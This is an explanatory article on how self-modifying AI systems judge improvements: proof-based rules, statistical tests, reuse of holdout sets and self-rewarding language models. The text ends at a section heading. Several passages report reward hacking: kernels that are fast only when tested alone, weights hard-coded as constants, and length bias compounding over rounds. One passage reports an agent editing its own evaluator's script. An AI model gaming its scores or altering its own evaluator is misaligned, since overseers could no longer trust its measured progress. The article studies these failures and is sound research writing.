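# How self-modifying AI systems judge whether a change to themselves is an improvement

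## How a system proposes, tests and keeps a change to itself

A self-modifying AI system is a program that changes part of itself and then runs in the changed form. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to the statistician I. J. Good, who suggested in 1966 that machines might one day design more capable successors, and to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Working systems try a change, measure the result, and keep the change if the measurement looks good. They rarely prove beforehand that it will help. When the changed system makes the next change, researchers call the process recursive self-improvement.

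The process depends on judging whether the new version is better than the old one. That judgement is affected by which versions the system compares, what scores them, how much evidence a change needs, and what the score leaves out.

### What a system can change

Most current self-modifying systems are built around a language model, a neural network that takes in text and produces a likely continuation. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers inside the network. There may be billions of them, and training adjusts them automatically, in many small steps, so that the network does better on examples or earns more reward. An agent is a language model that can also act, because ordinary software passes its output to tools such as a file editor or a web browser and feeds the results back. That software, the written instructions (prompts), the stored notes and the tools together make up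 the scaffold, which many papers call a harness.

Ren and colleagues describe an agent as its weights plus its scaffold, and count only a lasting change to either as self-improvement. An agent that learns a fact in one conversation and loses it when the conversation ends has not modified itself. Changing the weights is slow and expensive and affects everything the model does, while changing the scaffold is quicker and easier to undo.

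A system can also change earlier steps in the process that shapes its behavior. It can write or select its own training data, redesign a network's architecture (the kinds of layers and how they connect) and train the new design, or change the procedure by which it makes changes. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, describe a coding agent that keeps submitting fixes without testing them. The agent might add an instruction to run the tests to its prompt. It might instead change the rule that picks its training examples, so that it trains on more corrected cases of this mistake. Or it might change how it revises such rules, replacing a simple adjustment based on failure counts with a search over several possible rules.

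These changes also differ in how hard they are to check. To test the new prompt, the agent only has to attempt some tasks. To test the new selection rule, it must train a model with the rule and then test the model. To test a new way of revising rules, it must run trial rounds of improvement, each of which produces a model to test. Changes further upstream take more steps to score, so testing them costs more money and the scores depend more on luck.

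### One round of the loop

The version of the system currently in use is called the incumbent. Each round begins with a changed version, called the candidate, which the incumbent itself often produces. An evaluator scores the candidate, and an acceptance rule uses the score to determine whether to keep the change. An accepted candidate becomes the successor, and the next round starts from there. Otherwise, the incumbent stays. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reduces a round to three functions applied in order: P generates a candidate, F attaches feedback to it, and R selects what to retain. If A_t is the system in round t, the next system is R(A_t, F(P(A_t))).

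The evaluator is very often a benchmark, a fixed collection of tasks with a standard scoring method. Selection tasks are those whose scores determine which candidates the system keeps. A hidden test is an evaluation that the system cannot access while it makes changes.

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, ran a loop of this kind at the company Weco AI, on a stripped-down version of the company's research agent. The agent takes working code and a number to improve, such as a model's accuracy, and edits the code until a fixed budget runs out. In each round, a second agent read the earlier versions and their grades, then rewrote the incumbent's code to produce a candidate. The candidate could see a public score while it worked through the selection tasks, but the loop marked its final solutions on private data and averaged the results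 into a grade. If that grade beat the incumbent's, the candidate replaced it. Over eight days the loop tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, and the incumbent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778.

The candidate had no access to the private data in that set-up, so it could not tune its solutions to them. But the rewriting agent received the grades, and the loop used them to choose candidates. The grade is therefore a score on selection tasks, and a hidden test of the whole loop needs different data.

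Systems use different rules to decide which changes to keep. The simplest rule, which Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) call a greedy gate in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, keeps any candidate that scores higher than the current version. Zhou and colleagues group the rules they found by what is checked: whether the changed part works at all (for example, whether the code compiles), the result on a single task, the total on a benchmark, or a mixture of measures such as performance and cost. A fifth group of systems keeps every change without checking it, which is common when the change is a new note in the agent's memory. Some systems also keep an archive of earlier versions from which new candidates can branch, so an unpromising version is not lost for good.

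### Four meanings of "better"

Suppose an agent solves 30 of 60 coding tasks, then edits its own prompt and solves 33. A greedy rule accepts the edit because it raised the score. A test of this size is realistic. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe a coding agent that rewrites its own code, and they scored most of its versions on 60 tasks or fewer.

"The new version is better" could now mean any of these:

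- It scores higher on the selection tasks.
- It has more ability, and would do better on new tasks of the same kind.
- It is better at producing further improvements.
- It behaves more as its designers want.

The move from 30 to 33 establishes the higher score on the selection tasks and nothing else on the list.

An agent can solve more tasks without having become more able, because agents built on language models do not behave identically from run to run. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of solving each of 20 of the 60 tasks, and always solves or always fails each of the other 40. If the unchanged agent runs twice, it will solve at least three more tasks on the second run about one time in five. The rule would then record an improvement even though the agent's ability was the same.

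Repetition makes this worse, because a loop scores many candidates and keeps those that score well by luck. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, consider the case where no candidate is better than the starting system and scores differ only by independent random error. After 99 useless proposals, a greedy rule will have accepted about four on average, and the final score will exceed the first by about 2.5 standard deviations of the error. In the coin-flip example, one standard deviation is about 2.2 tasks, so the agent would appear to climb from 30 to between 35 and 36 without improving. Real candidates are not all useless and their errors are not independent, so these figures are a reference point rather than a forecast. But the problem also occurs in practice: when Gao and colleagues ran a greedy gate on three question-answering and coding benchmarks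 with two language models, an average of 45.59% of the updates it accepted were inferior.

The three extra tasks may also be a real gain, but one limited to those 60 tasks. Perhaps they all use the same software library, and the new prompt contains a tip about that library. Rerunning the 60 tasks would confirm the gain every time. Researchers can find out how narrow it is only by testing on tasks that played no part in choosing the edit, and many do not. Chen and colleagues looked at 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving and found that 60% reported results on such tasks. A language model did the first pass of that count. The share was 45% in a smaller random sample that a human coded independently. The lower figure is probably closer to the truth, because a third reader sided with the human in 174 of 177 disagreements.

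An agent's ability to make further improvements is a separate quality. Zhang and colleagues state their assumption that an agent that scores higher on coding tasks is a better coder, and so should be better at improving itself, since editing its own code is coding. This is plausible, but either the score or the ability to self-improve can rise without the other. Zhou and colleagues describe an agent whose searches for papers keep failing for reasons its logs do not record. The agent edits its logging code. The searches still fail and the score stays the same, but the new logs show a badly formatted date, which the agent can fix in the next round. A rule that required a higher score would have rejected the logging edit. Conversely, an edit that lets the agent solve three more tasks may not make it any better at editing itself.

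Weco's experiment is unusual in measuring more than the selection score, which clearly rose during the run. Srikanth and colleagues also tested three versions of their agent (the original and those accepted at steps 47 and 85) on four outside benchmarks that had no influence on the run. Both later versions beat the original on all four, which is good evidence that they were more capable on new tasks. On a set of 22 machine-learning competitions, however, the step-47 version did better than the step-85 version, which had the higher selection grade. The researchers then had the step-47 version do the rewriting, to see whether it was a better improver than the human-engineered agent used until then. The average grades after three runs each were 0.780 and 0.782, a result the researchers call inconclusive.

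Whether a version behaves more as its designers want is harder to test, since the score is only a stand-in for their wishes.

### Proxy scores, Goodhart's law and reward hacking

A proxy score is a measurement that stands in for what the designers want. For example, people want software that works, that others can maintain and that does not leak passwords, but they measure the number of tests passed because a computer can count that in seconds. This number may track the real aim quite well as long as nobody is trying to raise it.

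Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. A familiar example is schools teaching to the exam. A self-improvement loop automatically optimizes for its measure in every round.

Chen and colleagues write a candidate's score as r = u + e, where u is its true quality and e is the error in the score. Choosing the candidate with the highest r favours a high e as much as a high u, and the winner's expected error grows with the number of candidates scored. Repeated testing reduces the part of e that comes from chance, but not the part that comes from bias. If a judge gives long answers higher scores, it will do so on every repetition, and the system will learn to write long answers.

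Reward hacking means raising the proxy score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. It requires no intent to deceive. The agent whose score rose from 30 to 33 could have written code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs, or found a trick that the test's rules allow but that is useless outside the test.

Srikanth and colleagues measured a case of the second sort. They asked their agents to speed up GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips, and let them see how fast each kernel ran by itself. Then they used the kernels in training complete neural networks, where speed matters, and checked how much of the gain remained. By their measure, the original agent had hacked the reward in 55% of 38 cases, the step-85 version in 32%, and the human-engineered agent in 39%. The loop had never selected for less reward hacking, so the decline is a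 welcome surprise, but the acceptance rule would not have prevented a rise. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark misses properties such as safety and robustness, repeated self-modification could make matters worse with each generation.

A self-improving system can stall even when it doesn't game its test. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, who build self-improving agents at the University of Cambridge, point out that the loop keeps only what scores higher, so it can't choose between strong candidates once they all score about the same. Long searches with a fixed evaluator stalled this way in their own experiments. They also note that results depend heavily on the choice of test. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did better on a recent coding benchmark that rewrites its tasks to prevent memorisation, while Anthropic's Claude did better on another that tests whether a project could actually adopt the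 code.

### Who controls the score

It therefore matters a great deal whether the system can affect its own evaluator, and the main families of self-modifying system differ sharply in this respect.

| Family | What changes | What scores the change | Can the system influence the scorer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-based systems (the Gödel machine) | Any part of the program, including the part that searches for proofs | A formal proof that the rewrite raises expected reward | Only through a rewrite that it has first proved useful under its current rules |
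| Self-rewarding language models | Weights, through training on the model's own answers | The model's own marks for those answers | Yes: the same weights produce the answers and the marks, so training alters both |
| Self-play | Weights | Wins and losses against copies or earlier versions of the system | Partly: people set the rules of the game, but the opponents come from the system |
| Self-editing agents | Scaffold | Usually a benchmark that people chose | Not by design, though an agent may exploit weak tests or reach the scoring code |
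| Architecture search | The layout of a network, followed by fresh training | Performance of the trained network on data kept aside for the purpose | Very little, though a long search can end up fitting the quirks of those data |

The entries describe typical designs, and some systems don't fit them exactly. Weco's loop had a fixed acceptance rule and private data, and its designers meant to keep the agent and evaluator apart, but the agent's code could still change how the evaluator behaved. The scoring script for one selection task crashed on every test case if a single case failed, and the step-85 version contained a patch that stopped the crash. The patch did no harm, and Srikanth and colleagues observe that the system repaired the broken evaluation when it might have exploited it.

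## Accepting a change by proof or by statistical test

The strictest rule for accepting a self-modification is the Gödel machine's, which requires a proof and uses no score. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) sets out what a system would have to establish to be certain that a change is an improvement.

### The Gödel machine

The machine begins with two programs that share its computing time. One interacts with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other, the proof searcher, looks for useful rewrites. Usefulness is defined by a utility function u, which in the standard version is the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's lifetime.

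The proof searcher works from axioms that describe how each hardware instruction changes the machine's memory, which events bring positive or negative reward, and whatever the designers know about the environment, including its probabilities. The axioms also include the rules of arithmetic and probability, the utility function, and the machine's starting code. A program can contain a full description of itself without circularity, just as some programs print their own source code.

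The searcher runs many small programs, called proof techniques, each of which builds a proof line by line. A technique can add a line only by copying an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or recording what some part of memory held at a stated time, so every line is correct if the axioms are. It also writes a candidate program, called switchprog. The search succeeds when the last line of a proof has this form, for some time t₁:

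u(switch to switchprog at t₁) > u(do not switch at t₁)

The machine checks that enough time remains before t₁, waits, and then hands control to switchprog, which may overwrite almost everything, including the proof searcher.

The rule is demanding because the right-hand side of the inequality, the utility of not switching, includes the chance that the machine will find a better rewrite if it keeps searching. A proof of the inequality therefore shows that switching now is better than waiting for anything the search would produce later. Schmidhuber calls an accepted rewrite globally optimal in this sense, but the new program need not be the best possible one. The result holds only if the axioms are consistent and true. With a wrong axiom about the environment, the machine could prove that a harmful rewrite is useful.

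The Gödel machine compares the futures that would follow from accepting or rejecting an edit, including all later rewrites, whereas a greedy gate compares only current scores. In principle, the Gödel machine could therefore accept an edit that only improves an agent's logs, which a greedy gate would reject. It could also replace its own utility function, but only if the old function ranks the replacement higher.

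Some of these proofs are easy, because the machine only has to show which utility is larger, not calculate either one. Schmidhuber's example is doubling the speed of one of the proof searcher's subroutines at negligible cost. Most useful changes are harder to prove. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic has true statements it cannot prove, so the machine will miss some good rewrites however long it searches. Schmidhuber doubts that such limits matter much to a machine with a finite life. He is probably right, if only because the machine will run out of time first. The initial searcher gives each proof technique a share of time that shrinks exponentially with the technique's length. With 10 possible instructions, a technique 20 instructions long gets about one part in 10²⁰ of the time.

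The axioms are an even bigger problem. A proof that a new prompt will help a coding agent would need axioms describing the tasks that users will bring and how a network with billions of weights responds to text, and nobody knows how to write those down. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) also argue in *Statistical Gödel Machines* that formal reasoning can handle chance, but complex learning systems rarely come with the model and the proof that it needs. More capable theorem provers would shorten the search but would not supply the missing axioms.

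Proofs of more modest claims are feasible. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes that programs attach a proof to each change they make to themselves, and argues that progress in program verification and language models makes the idea worth revisiting. For instance, proving that new code never writes outside its own folder doesn't require a model of the users, but it also doesn't show whether the new code is better.

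### Trusting a successor that reasons in the same system

Even with perfect axioms, agents that approve successors similar to themselves, generation after generation, would face a logical obstacle. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described it in 2013 and called such agents tiling agents.

Suppose an incumbent reasons in a formal system T, and a candidate will act only after proving in T that its action is safe. The incumbent can confirm this from the candidate's code, but to approve the candidate, it must also conclude that the candidate's actions will in fact be safe. For that it needs the principle "if T proves that an action is safe, then the action is safe", and the principle must cover actions that the incumbent cannot foresee. This kind of reasoning is usually called Vingean reflection, and an Alignment Forum entry, *Vingean reflection*, illustrates it with the chess computer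 Deep Blue. Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its moves, but they knew how it searched through possible games, which gave them good grounds to believe that it would play to win.

Löb's theorem (1955) rules out the principle. For any statement φ, if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T already proves φ. The proof uses a sentence L that means "if T proves L, then φ".

1. Suppose T proves L. Then T also proves that it proves L, and the two together give φ.
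2. T is strong enough to carry out step 1 itself, so T proves "if T proves L, then T proves φ".
3. Add the principle "if T proves φ, then φ". The result is "if T proves L, then φ", which is L itself.
4. So T proves L, and by step 1 it proves φ.

If T contained the principle for every statement, T would prove every statement, including false ones. If T has the principle only for statements it can already prove, the incumbent must prove in advance that each of the candidate's actions is safe, which defeats the purpose of building a more capable successor. A Gödel machine has the same problem whenever the value of a rewrite depends on the proofs that will justify later rewrites.

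Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares worked on the problem in a technical report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), they saw it as one part of keeping an agent that can improve itself aligned with human interests.

One response is to give the successor a weaker formal system. A stronger system can prove a weaker one sound, so the incumbent can approve the successor. But each generation can then prove less than its parent, so the chain must end. Another construction, parametric polymorphism, adds an unspecified number k to the system. While k is above zero, the incumbent may accept any statement its successor proves, after replacing k with k − 1 in that statement. Mathematicians reasoning outside the system can show that k may be arbitrarily large, so the chain can be any length. But it is unclear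 what value an agent that believed such axioms would think k had.

Repairs of this sort can cause the procrastination paradox. If every agent can trust its successor to reach the goal, each can leave the work to the next, and none ever does it. The post *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* reports that parametric polymorphism and another construction, the consistency waterfall, avoid both this paradox and Löb's obstacle, but it still lists an agent's trust in its own reasoning as an open problem.

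Agents can also avoid Löb's obstacle by reasoning probabilistically. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with this observation and sketch conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility keep their properties over time. These are early results about idealised agents. The self-editing agents that people run in practice avoid the obstacle more simply, because they don't require a proof before accepting a change.

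### The best of many noisy scores

Systems that don't require a proof judge a change by its score, which depends partly on luck. Suppose 80 candidates are exact copies of an agent with a 40% chance of solving any given task, and each copy attempts 60 tasks once. A copy solves 24 tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 3.8. The best of the 80 will solve about 33 on average, or 55%.

A single copy reaches 33 by luck only about once in 75 tries, so the winner's result, seen alone, would look like strong evidence of a better agent. But in 80 tries, about one such result is expected by chance. On 60 new tasks, the winner would solve 24 on average. The calculation assumes that every task is equally uncertain. If the agent always solves some tasks and always fails others, scores vary less by chance and the winner's advantage is smaller.

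The obvious remedy is to test the winner again on fresh tasks, and the question is how many it needs. Let the candidate and the incumbent attempt the same tasks, and for each one subtract the incumbent's score from the candidate's. Wu and colleagues give a number of pairs n that is always sufficient for a simple test of the average difference:

n > (2/μ²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))²

Here μ is the true gain, α is the permitted chance of accepting a candidate that is no better, and β is the chance of missing a real gain. For a gain of 5 percentage points (μ = 0.05), a 5% chance of false acceptance (α = 0.05) and an 80% chance of detection (β = 0.2), the two square roots are 1.73 and 1.27. The square of their sum is 9.0, and multiplying that by 2/0.0025 = 800 gives about 7,200 paired trials. Detecting a gain half as large would take four times as many trials.

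This bound covers the worst case, and a test designed for tasks with right-or-wrong answers can work with far fewer pairs. If the two versions disagree on a quarter of the tasks, the usual approximation gives about 620 pairs. That is still about ten times the 60 tasks in the example, and a typical loop has dozens of candidates to test.

### Confirmation with an error budget

Wu and colleagues build an acceptance rule around fresh tests of this kind, which they call a Statistical Gödel Machine. It replaces the proof with a statistical test and sets a limit on errors over the system's whole life. One round goes as follows:

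1. The system proposes changes in any way it likes and screens them on development data.
2. It picks one candidate and freezes it, together with the incumbent, the scoring rule, the sampling method and the statistical test.
3. It opens confirmation attempt number k and sets aside an error allowance α_k before seeing any of the new results.
4. It collects fresh paired results. If the test passes at level α_k, the candidate replaces the incumbent. If not, the incumbent stays.
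5. It records the attempt and the spent allowance, even if the attempt failed or crashed, and continues from whichever version is now in use.

The allowances must add up to no more than a chosen total δ. One suitable schedule is α_k = δ/[k(k+1)] for the kth attempt. Since 1/[k(k+1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k+1), successive terms cancel and the infinite sum is δ. With δ = 5%, the first attempt gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%.

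The probability of ever accepting a non-improvement, over an unlimited number of attempts, is at most δ. On attempt k, a valid test accepts a candidate that is no better than the incumbent with probability at most α_k, whatever happened earlier. The probability of making at least one such error is at most the sum of the α_k, which is at most δ. This bound does not require the attempts to be independent, which matters because each candidate depends on what the system accepted before. If the scoring rule stays the same, then with probability at least 1 − δ every accepted change is a real improvement in the quantity the rule measures.

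One test that fits this scheme works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with one dollar and stakes a fixed fraction of the current total on each pair, winning when only the candidate solves the task and losing when only the incumbent does. The test accepts the candidate if the total reaches 1/α dollars, which is $20 at α = 5%. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the bets are at best fair, and the chance of ever reaching that total is at most α. Researchers can check the running total as often as they like, whereas an ordinary fixed-size test allows only one look, at a sample size chosen beforehand.

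Wu and colleagues tested the rule on a small problem in which they knew the true quality of every version. The system approximated the areas under 36 curves, and a change altered how finely it divided each curve. A version's true quality was the share of the 36 areas that it got right to within 0.001. They ran each rule 2,000 times, with 40 rounds per run. Screening used eight paired trials, and confirmation used up to 1,024 more.

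| Acceptance rule | Runs that accepted at least one non-improvement | Average final success rate | Paired trials per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening only | 76.5% | 75.82% | 320 |
| Screening, then a 5% test each time | 0% | 77.68% | 2,634 |
| Screening, then a test with a shared 5% budget | 0% | 77.66% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.22% | 0 |

Screening alone made a mistake in most runs, and each of those runs included a change that did actual harm. It still finished less than two points behind the stricter rules, using about a ninth of the resources. The shared budget was no better here than testing each candidate at 5%. When the researchers required accuracy to within 0.0001, even screening made no mistakes, and all three rules that accepted changes ended at 60.96%.

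In a second set of simulations, candidates could be useful, useless or harmful. The shared budget reduced the share of runs with an error from 3.35–3.95% to 0.15–0.20%. Nearly all the errors it prevented were acceptances of useless changes, which did not lower performance. It also rejected more useful changes, and final performance was lower in all four settings. Where the largest available gain was 0.10, it accepted 0.32 useful changes per run, against 1.30 for the separate 5% tests. Part of this difference was due to the particular test, which staked 20% of its total on each pair, slightly too much for the total to grow in the long run when the gain is 0.10.

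The researchers also made two attempts with a real image classifier, using 25,000 paired images for each. The first candidate gained 11.9 points on the confirmation images and replaced the incumbent. The second had gained 0.43 points on the development data but lost 0.016 points on confirmation, and the system rejected it. Confirmation took about half a minute per attempt, compared with four hours of training, but an agent that spends an hour on each coding task would need years of computing time for the same number of pairs.

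The guarantee holds only if the new results are a fair sample of whatever the score is meant to represent and the version installed is exactly the version tested. The candidate must also have no way to change the evaluator, the confirmation data or the record of allowances already used, so the system can modify itself only outside this protected part. The guarantee covers only the declared score. If that score is a poor proxy for improvement, the rule will very reliably accept changes that raise it, whether or not they make the system better. Unlike Schmidhuber's theorem, the guarantee does not take into account what the system might have found by continuing to search.

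It also does not guarantee progress. Because the allowances shrink, later candidates need stronger evidence. By the sufficient bound, about 13,100 pairs are enough to detect a 5-point gain on the tenth attempt, and about 18,200 on the hundredth. That growth is slow, but many systems have a fixed number of tasks. In one of Wu and colleagues' calculations, with at most 512 trials per attempt, the chance of accepting a true gain of 0.10 fell from 23.6% on the first attempt to 4.6% on the tenth. They prove that the total number of accepted changes is finite under conditions that include such a fixed cap.

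### Using the same test again

New test tasks take a lot of work to create, so most loops score every candidate on the same ones. This reuse undermines the statistical guarantee even if nobody looks at the answers. Each decision to accept or reject a change reveals a little about the test set, and those decisions shape the system that produces the next candidate. After enough rounds, the current version may be fitted to the quirks of that particular test set.

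Wu and colleagues show that a system can validly test changes on the same fixed pool of tasks every time, provided it draws a new random sample from the pool after freezing the candidate. A pass then shows that the candidate is better on that pool, but is not evidence about tasks outside it. A coding agent that had gradually learned the pool's quirks would legitimately pass, even if it were no better at other tasks.

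In 2015, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed the reusable holdout, a method for getting more use out of one held-out set. The analyst can query the held-out data only through an algorithm, which compares each question's answer on the training data with its answer on the held-out data. If the two roughly agree, the algorithm returns the training answer, which reveals almost nothing new about the held-out data. If they differ, it returns the held-out answer with random noise added and counts the question toward a fixed limit. The set stays reliable for many more questions than it otherwise would, though not for an unlimited number.

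In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) use learning theory to ask how many different models a system could reach under its own rules for modifying itself, rather than how often it consults the data. They treat all these models as one family. The standard measure of a family's capacity is its VC dimension, the largest number of examples for which the family can match every possible assignment of two labels. A family with high capacity can fit almost anything, including noise, so a good fit is weak evidence that a change is an improvement.

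The main theorem is that a self-modifying system keeps a general guarantee of learning if and only if this combined family has finite capacity. The guarantee is that enough examples will bring the system close to the best model in the family, whatever the source of the data. Both directions follow from classical results. If the capacity is finite, some number of examples is enough for every source of data, and if it is infinite, no number is.

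Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a system that classifies numbers by the sign of a polynomial. The system is allowed to raise the polynomial's degree by one whenever its internal measure of success goes up. Each increase can only help it fit the data it has, so each one looks reasonable. With no limit on the degree, the system can eventually fit any finite set of labels, and its success on past data no longer supports a general prediction about new data.

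They propose an acceptance rule with two parts, called Two-Gate:

- **Validation:** the candidate's error on a validation set must be lower than the incumbent's by at least 2ε + τ.
- **Capacity:** the candidate must belong to a family chosen before anyone looks at the validation set, with capacity no greater than a fixed limit K.

Here ε is a margin large enough that, with high probability, the measured error of every model in the family is within ε of its true error. An accepted candidate's measured error is at least 2ε + τ below the incumbent's. Inaccuracy in the two measurements can then account for at most 2ε of that difference, so the true error has fallen by at least τ. Because the margin covers every model in the family at once, the system can reuse the same validation set as often as it likes, provided it did not use that set to choose the family or the thresholds.

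The rule requires a large margin. Leaving out constants, ε is about √(K/n) for n validation examples. With a capacity of 1,000 and 100,000 examples, ε is 0.1, so a candidate would have to win by more than 20 percentage points. Modern neural networks have far higher capacities, and they often do well on new data even though this kind of theory gives no useful guarantee for them. Exceeding the capacity limit therefore removes a worst-case guarantee, but it does not mean that the system will fail. Wang and colleagues also point out that the rule gives no protection if the system can rewrite it. Either something outside the system must keep the rule fixed, or every change to the rule must pass a similar check.

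### A rule from a working system

Working systems tend to have acceptance rules that are looser and cover more. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent that edits its own prompts, tools and stored lessons. A protected program, the kernel, first checks that an edit changes only permitted files, and no more than 12 of them. It then scores the edited agent from 0 to 1 on two sets of tasks, one used in making improvements and one held out. The kernel accepts the edit if neither score falls by more than 0.03 and the cost is at most 1.5 times the current version's. If the gain is greater than 0.3, it holds the edit for a person to review.

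The 0.03 is a noise band, meaning that the kernel treats differences within it as chance. Ganesan does not derive it from the number of tasks or attach an error rate to it. It also works in the opposite direction from the statistical rules above, because a slightly worse candidate can still pass. Since each comparison is with the latest incumbent, ten accepted edits that each lost 0.03 would lower the score by 0.3. Wu and colleagues mention that researchers who study updates to medical software call this kind of decline bio-creep.

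A very large gain is the easiest kind to confirm with a statistical test, but it may mean that the candidate has found a fault in the scoring. The human review addresses this problem, which the statistical rules do not. Ganesan had reason to worry about it, because one agent appeared to shrink a neural network to a single parameter by writing its other four weights into the code as constants. That happened while the system was working on research problems, which this gate does not cover.

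Ganesan reports only one edit that went through full grading. The edit added four lessons the system had drawn from its earlier runs, such as not repeating searches that had already failed. The score on the first set rose from 0.927 to 0.944, and both versions scored a perfect 1.000 on the held-out set. Grading took 57 minutes and cost $8.22. With one run per version, the gain was within the noise, but the kernel rejected the edit because the new version cost 2.02 times as much to run.

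## Language models that grade their own answers

A self-rewarding language model scores its own answers and uses the scores to choose which ones to learn from, so each round of training also changes the evaluator. The basic method has no rule for accepting or rejecting a new version as a whole. Each version replaces the previous one whether or not it is better.

### The self-rewarding loop

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. Developers usually train a model on preferences by fitting a separate reward model to people's choices between answers, freezing it, and using its scores as the reward. A frozen reward model cannot improve, so Yuan and colleagues wanted one that would improve along with the model it was training.

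They started with Llama 2 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights. They first trained it on 3,200 human-written examples of good answers and 1,630 examples of judging. A model wrote the assessments in the judging examples, and the researchers kept those that ranked the answers as people had. Each round then goes as follows:

1. A model writes new prompts by imitating existing ones. In the main runs a fixed model did this, though the researchers showed that the model in training can do it too.
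2. The model in training writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model marks each answer out of 5, three times, and the loop averages the marks. A written rubric adds one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise.
4. The highest-scoring answer becomes the preferred one and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one. If their scores are equal, the loop drops the pair.
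5. The model trains on the pairs, which produces the successor.

The training step is direct preference optimization (DPO), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced as a way to learn from preferences without reinforcement learning. Let π_θ(y|x) be the probability that the model in training gives to answer y for prompt x, and let π_ref(y|x) be the probability under a fixed reference model, often the incumbent. With y_w as the preferred answer and y_l as the rejected one, the loss for one pair is:

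L = −log σ( β log[π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability, and β controls how far the model moves from the reference. If the reference is the incumbent, both ratios start at 1, so the expression in brackets is 0 and the loss is 0.693. If training then doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, with β = 0.1 as in Yuan and colleagues' runs, the expression becomes 0.139 and the loss falls to 0.626.

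The loss uses only which of the two answers scored higher, so it treats a pair with scores of 4.2 and 4.1 the same way as a pair with scores of 5 and 1.

The term β log[π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] also works as an implicit reward, because it reflects how much more likely the trained model is than the reference model to produce an answer. A self-rewarding model therefore provides two scores for each answer, one that it writes using the rubric and one implied by its own probabilities.

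### What three iterations achieved

Yuan and colleagues count the initial training on human data as the first iteration, so their three iterations include two rounds of self-reward.

| Version | New training data | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Answer pairs ranked as people ranked them | Average answer length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Human-written answers and judging examples | 9.94% | 78.7% | 1,092 |
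| Second | 3,964 self-marked pairs | 15.38% | 80.4% | 1,552 |
| Third | 6,942 self-marked pairs | 20.44% | 81.7% | 2,552 |

The win rates come from OpenAI's GPT-4, which compared the models' answers to 805 prompts. The researchers themselves compared answers to 50 prompts, without knowing which model had written which, and found the same trend.

Judging improved much less than the win rate. The judging examples had raised the model's accuracy from 65.1% to 78.7%, and the two rounds of self-reward added only 3.0 points, so most of the gain came from human rankings. The researchers also used an outside model, Anthropic's Claude 2, to decide when to stop training by comparing successive copies of the model saved every 200 steps.

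Gains in mathematics and reasoning were small, and accuracy on a set of school maths problems fell from 60.27% to 57.70% over the two rounds. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) addresses this weakness by having the model judge individual steps of its reasoning.

The win rate doubled, but the answers also became more than twice as long. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may explain part of the gain, since judges tend to favour longer answers.

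### How a small bias toward length can grow

Suppose a judge marks fairly, except that it adds 0.1 points for every 100 words. A 100-word answer deserves 4.0, and a 400-word answer to the same question deserves 3.8. The judge gives them 4.1 and 4.2. The longer answer scores higher, so DPO trains the model to prefer it.

Suppose the next version's answers are all 50% longer, so a similar pair has 150 and 600 words. The longer answer's advantage grows from 0.30 points to 0.45, and the judge prefers it whenever its true quality is less than 0.45 points behind. The judge therefore misranks more pairs, even though its bias per word hasn't changed. But the judge uses the same weights that training has just shifted towards long text, so its bias per word may grow too. If the bonus rises to 0.12 points per 100 words, the advantage becomes 0.54 points.

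Zhou, Guo and colleagues measured the effect on Mistral-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion weights, in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025). Over three rounds, its win rate rose from 16.1% to 28.4%, and its average answer grew from 1,549 to 2,871 characters. Its length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's preference for long answers, rose from 23.5% to 26.7% in the first round, then fell back to 24.0%. The overall gain was therefore 0.5 points with the correction, compared with 12.3 points without it.

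A simple change to how the loop picks pairs prevents most of this growth. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) treats all answers that score close to the top as equally good and chooses the shortest. It also rejects the longest of those that score close to the bottom. In the example above, the 100-word answer would be chosen, because 4.1 and 4.2 are nearly the same mark. With this change, four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding raised the length-controlled win rate of an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model from 25.5% to 35.5%, while its answers stayed at about 2,000 characters. So self-rewarding can produce gains that are not just extra length, at least when a GPT-4 model judges the comparison.

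### A model that judges its own judgements

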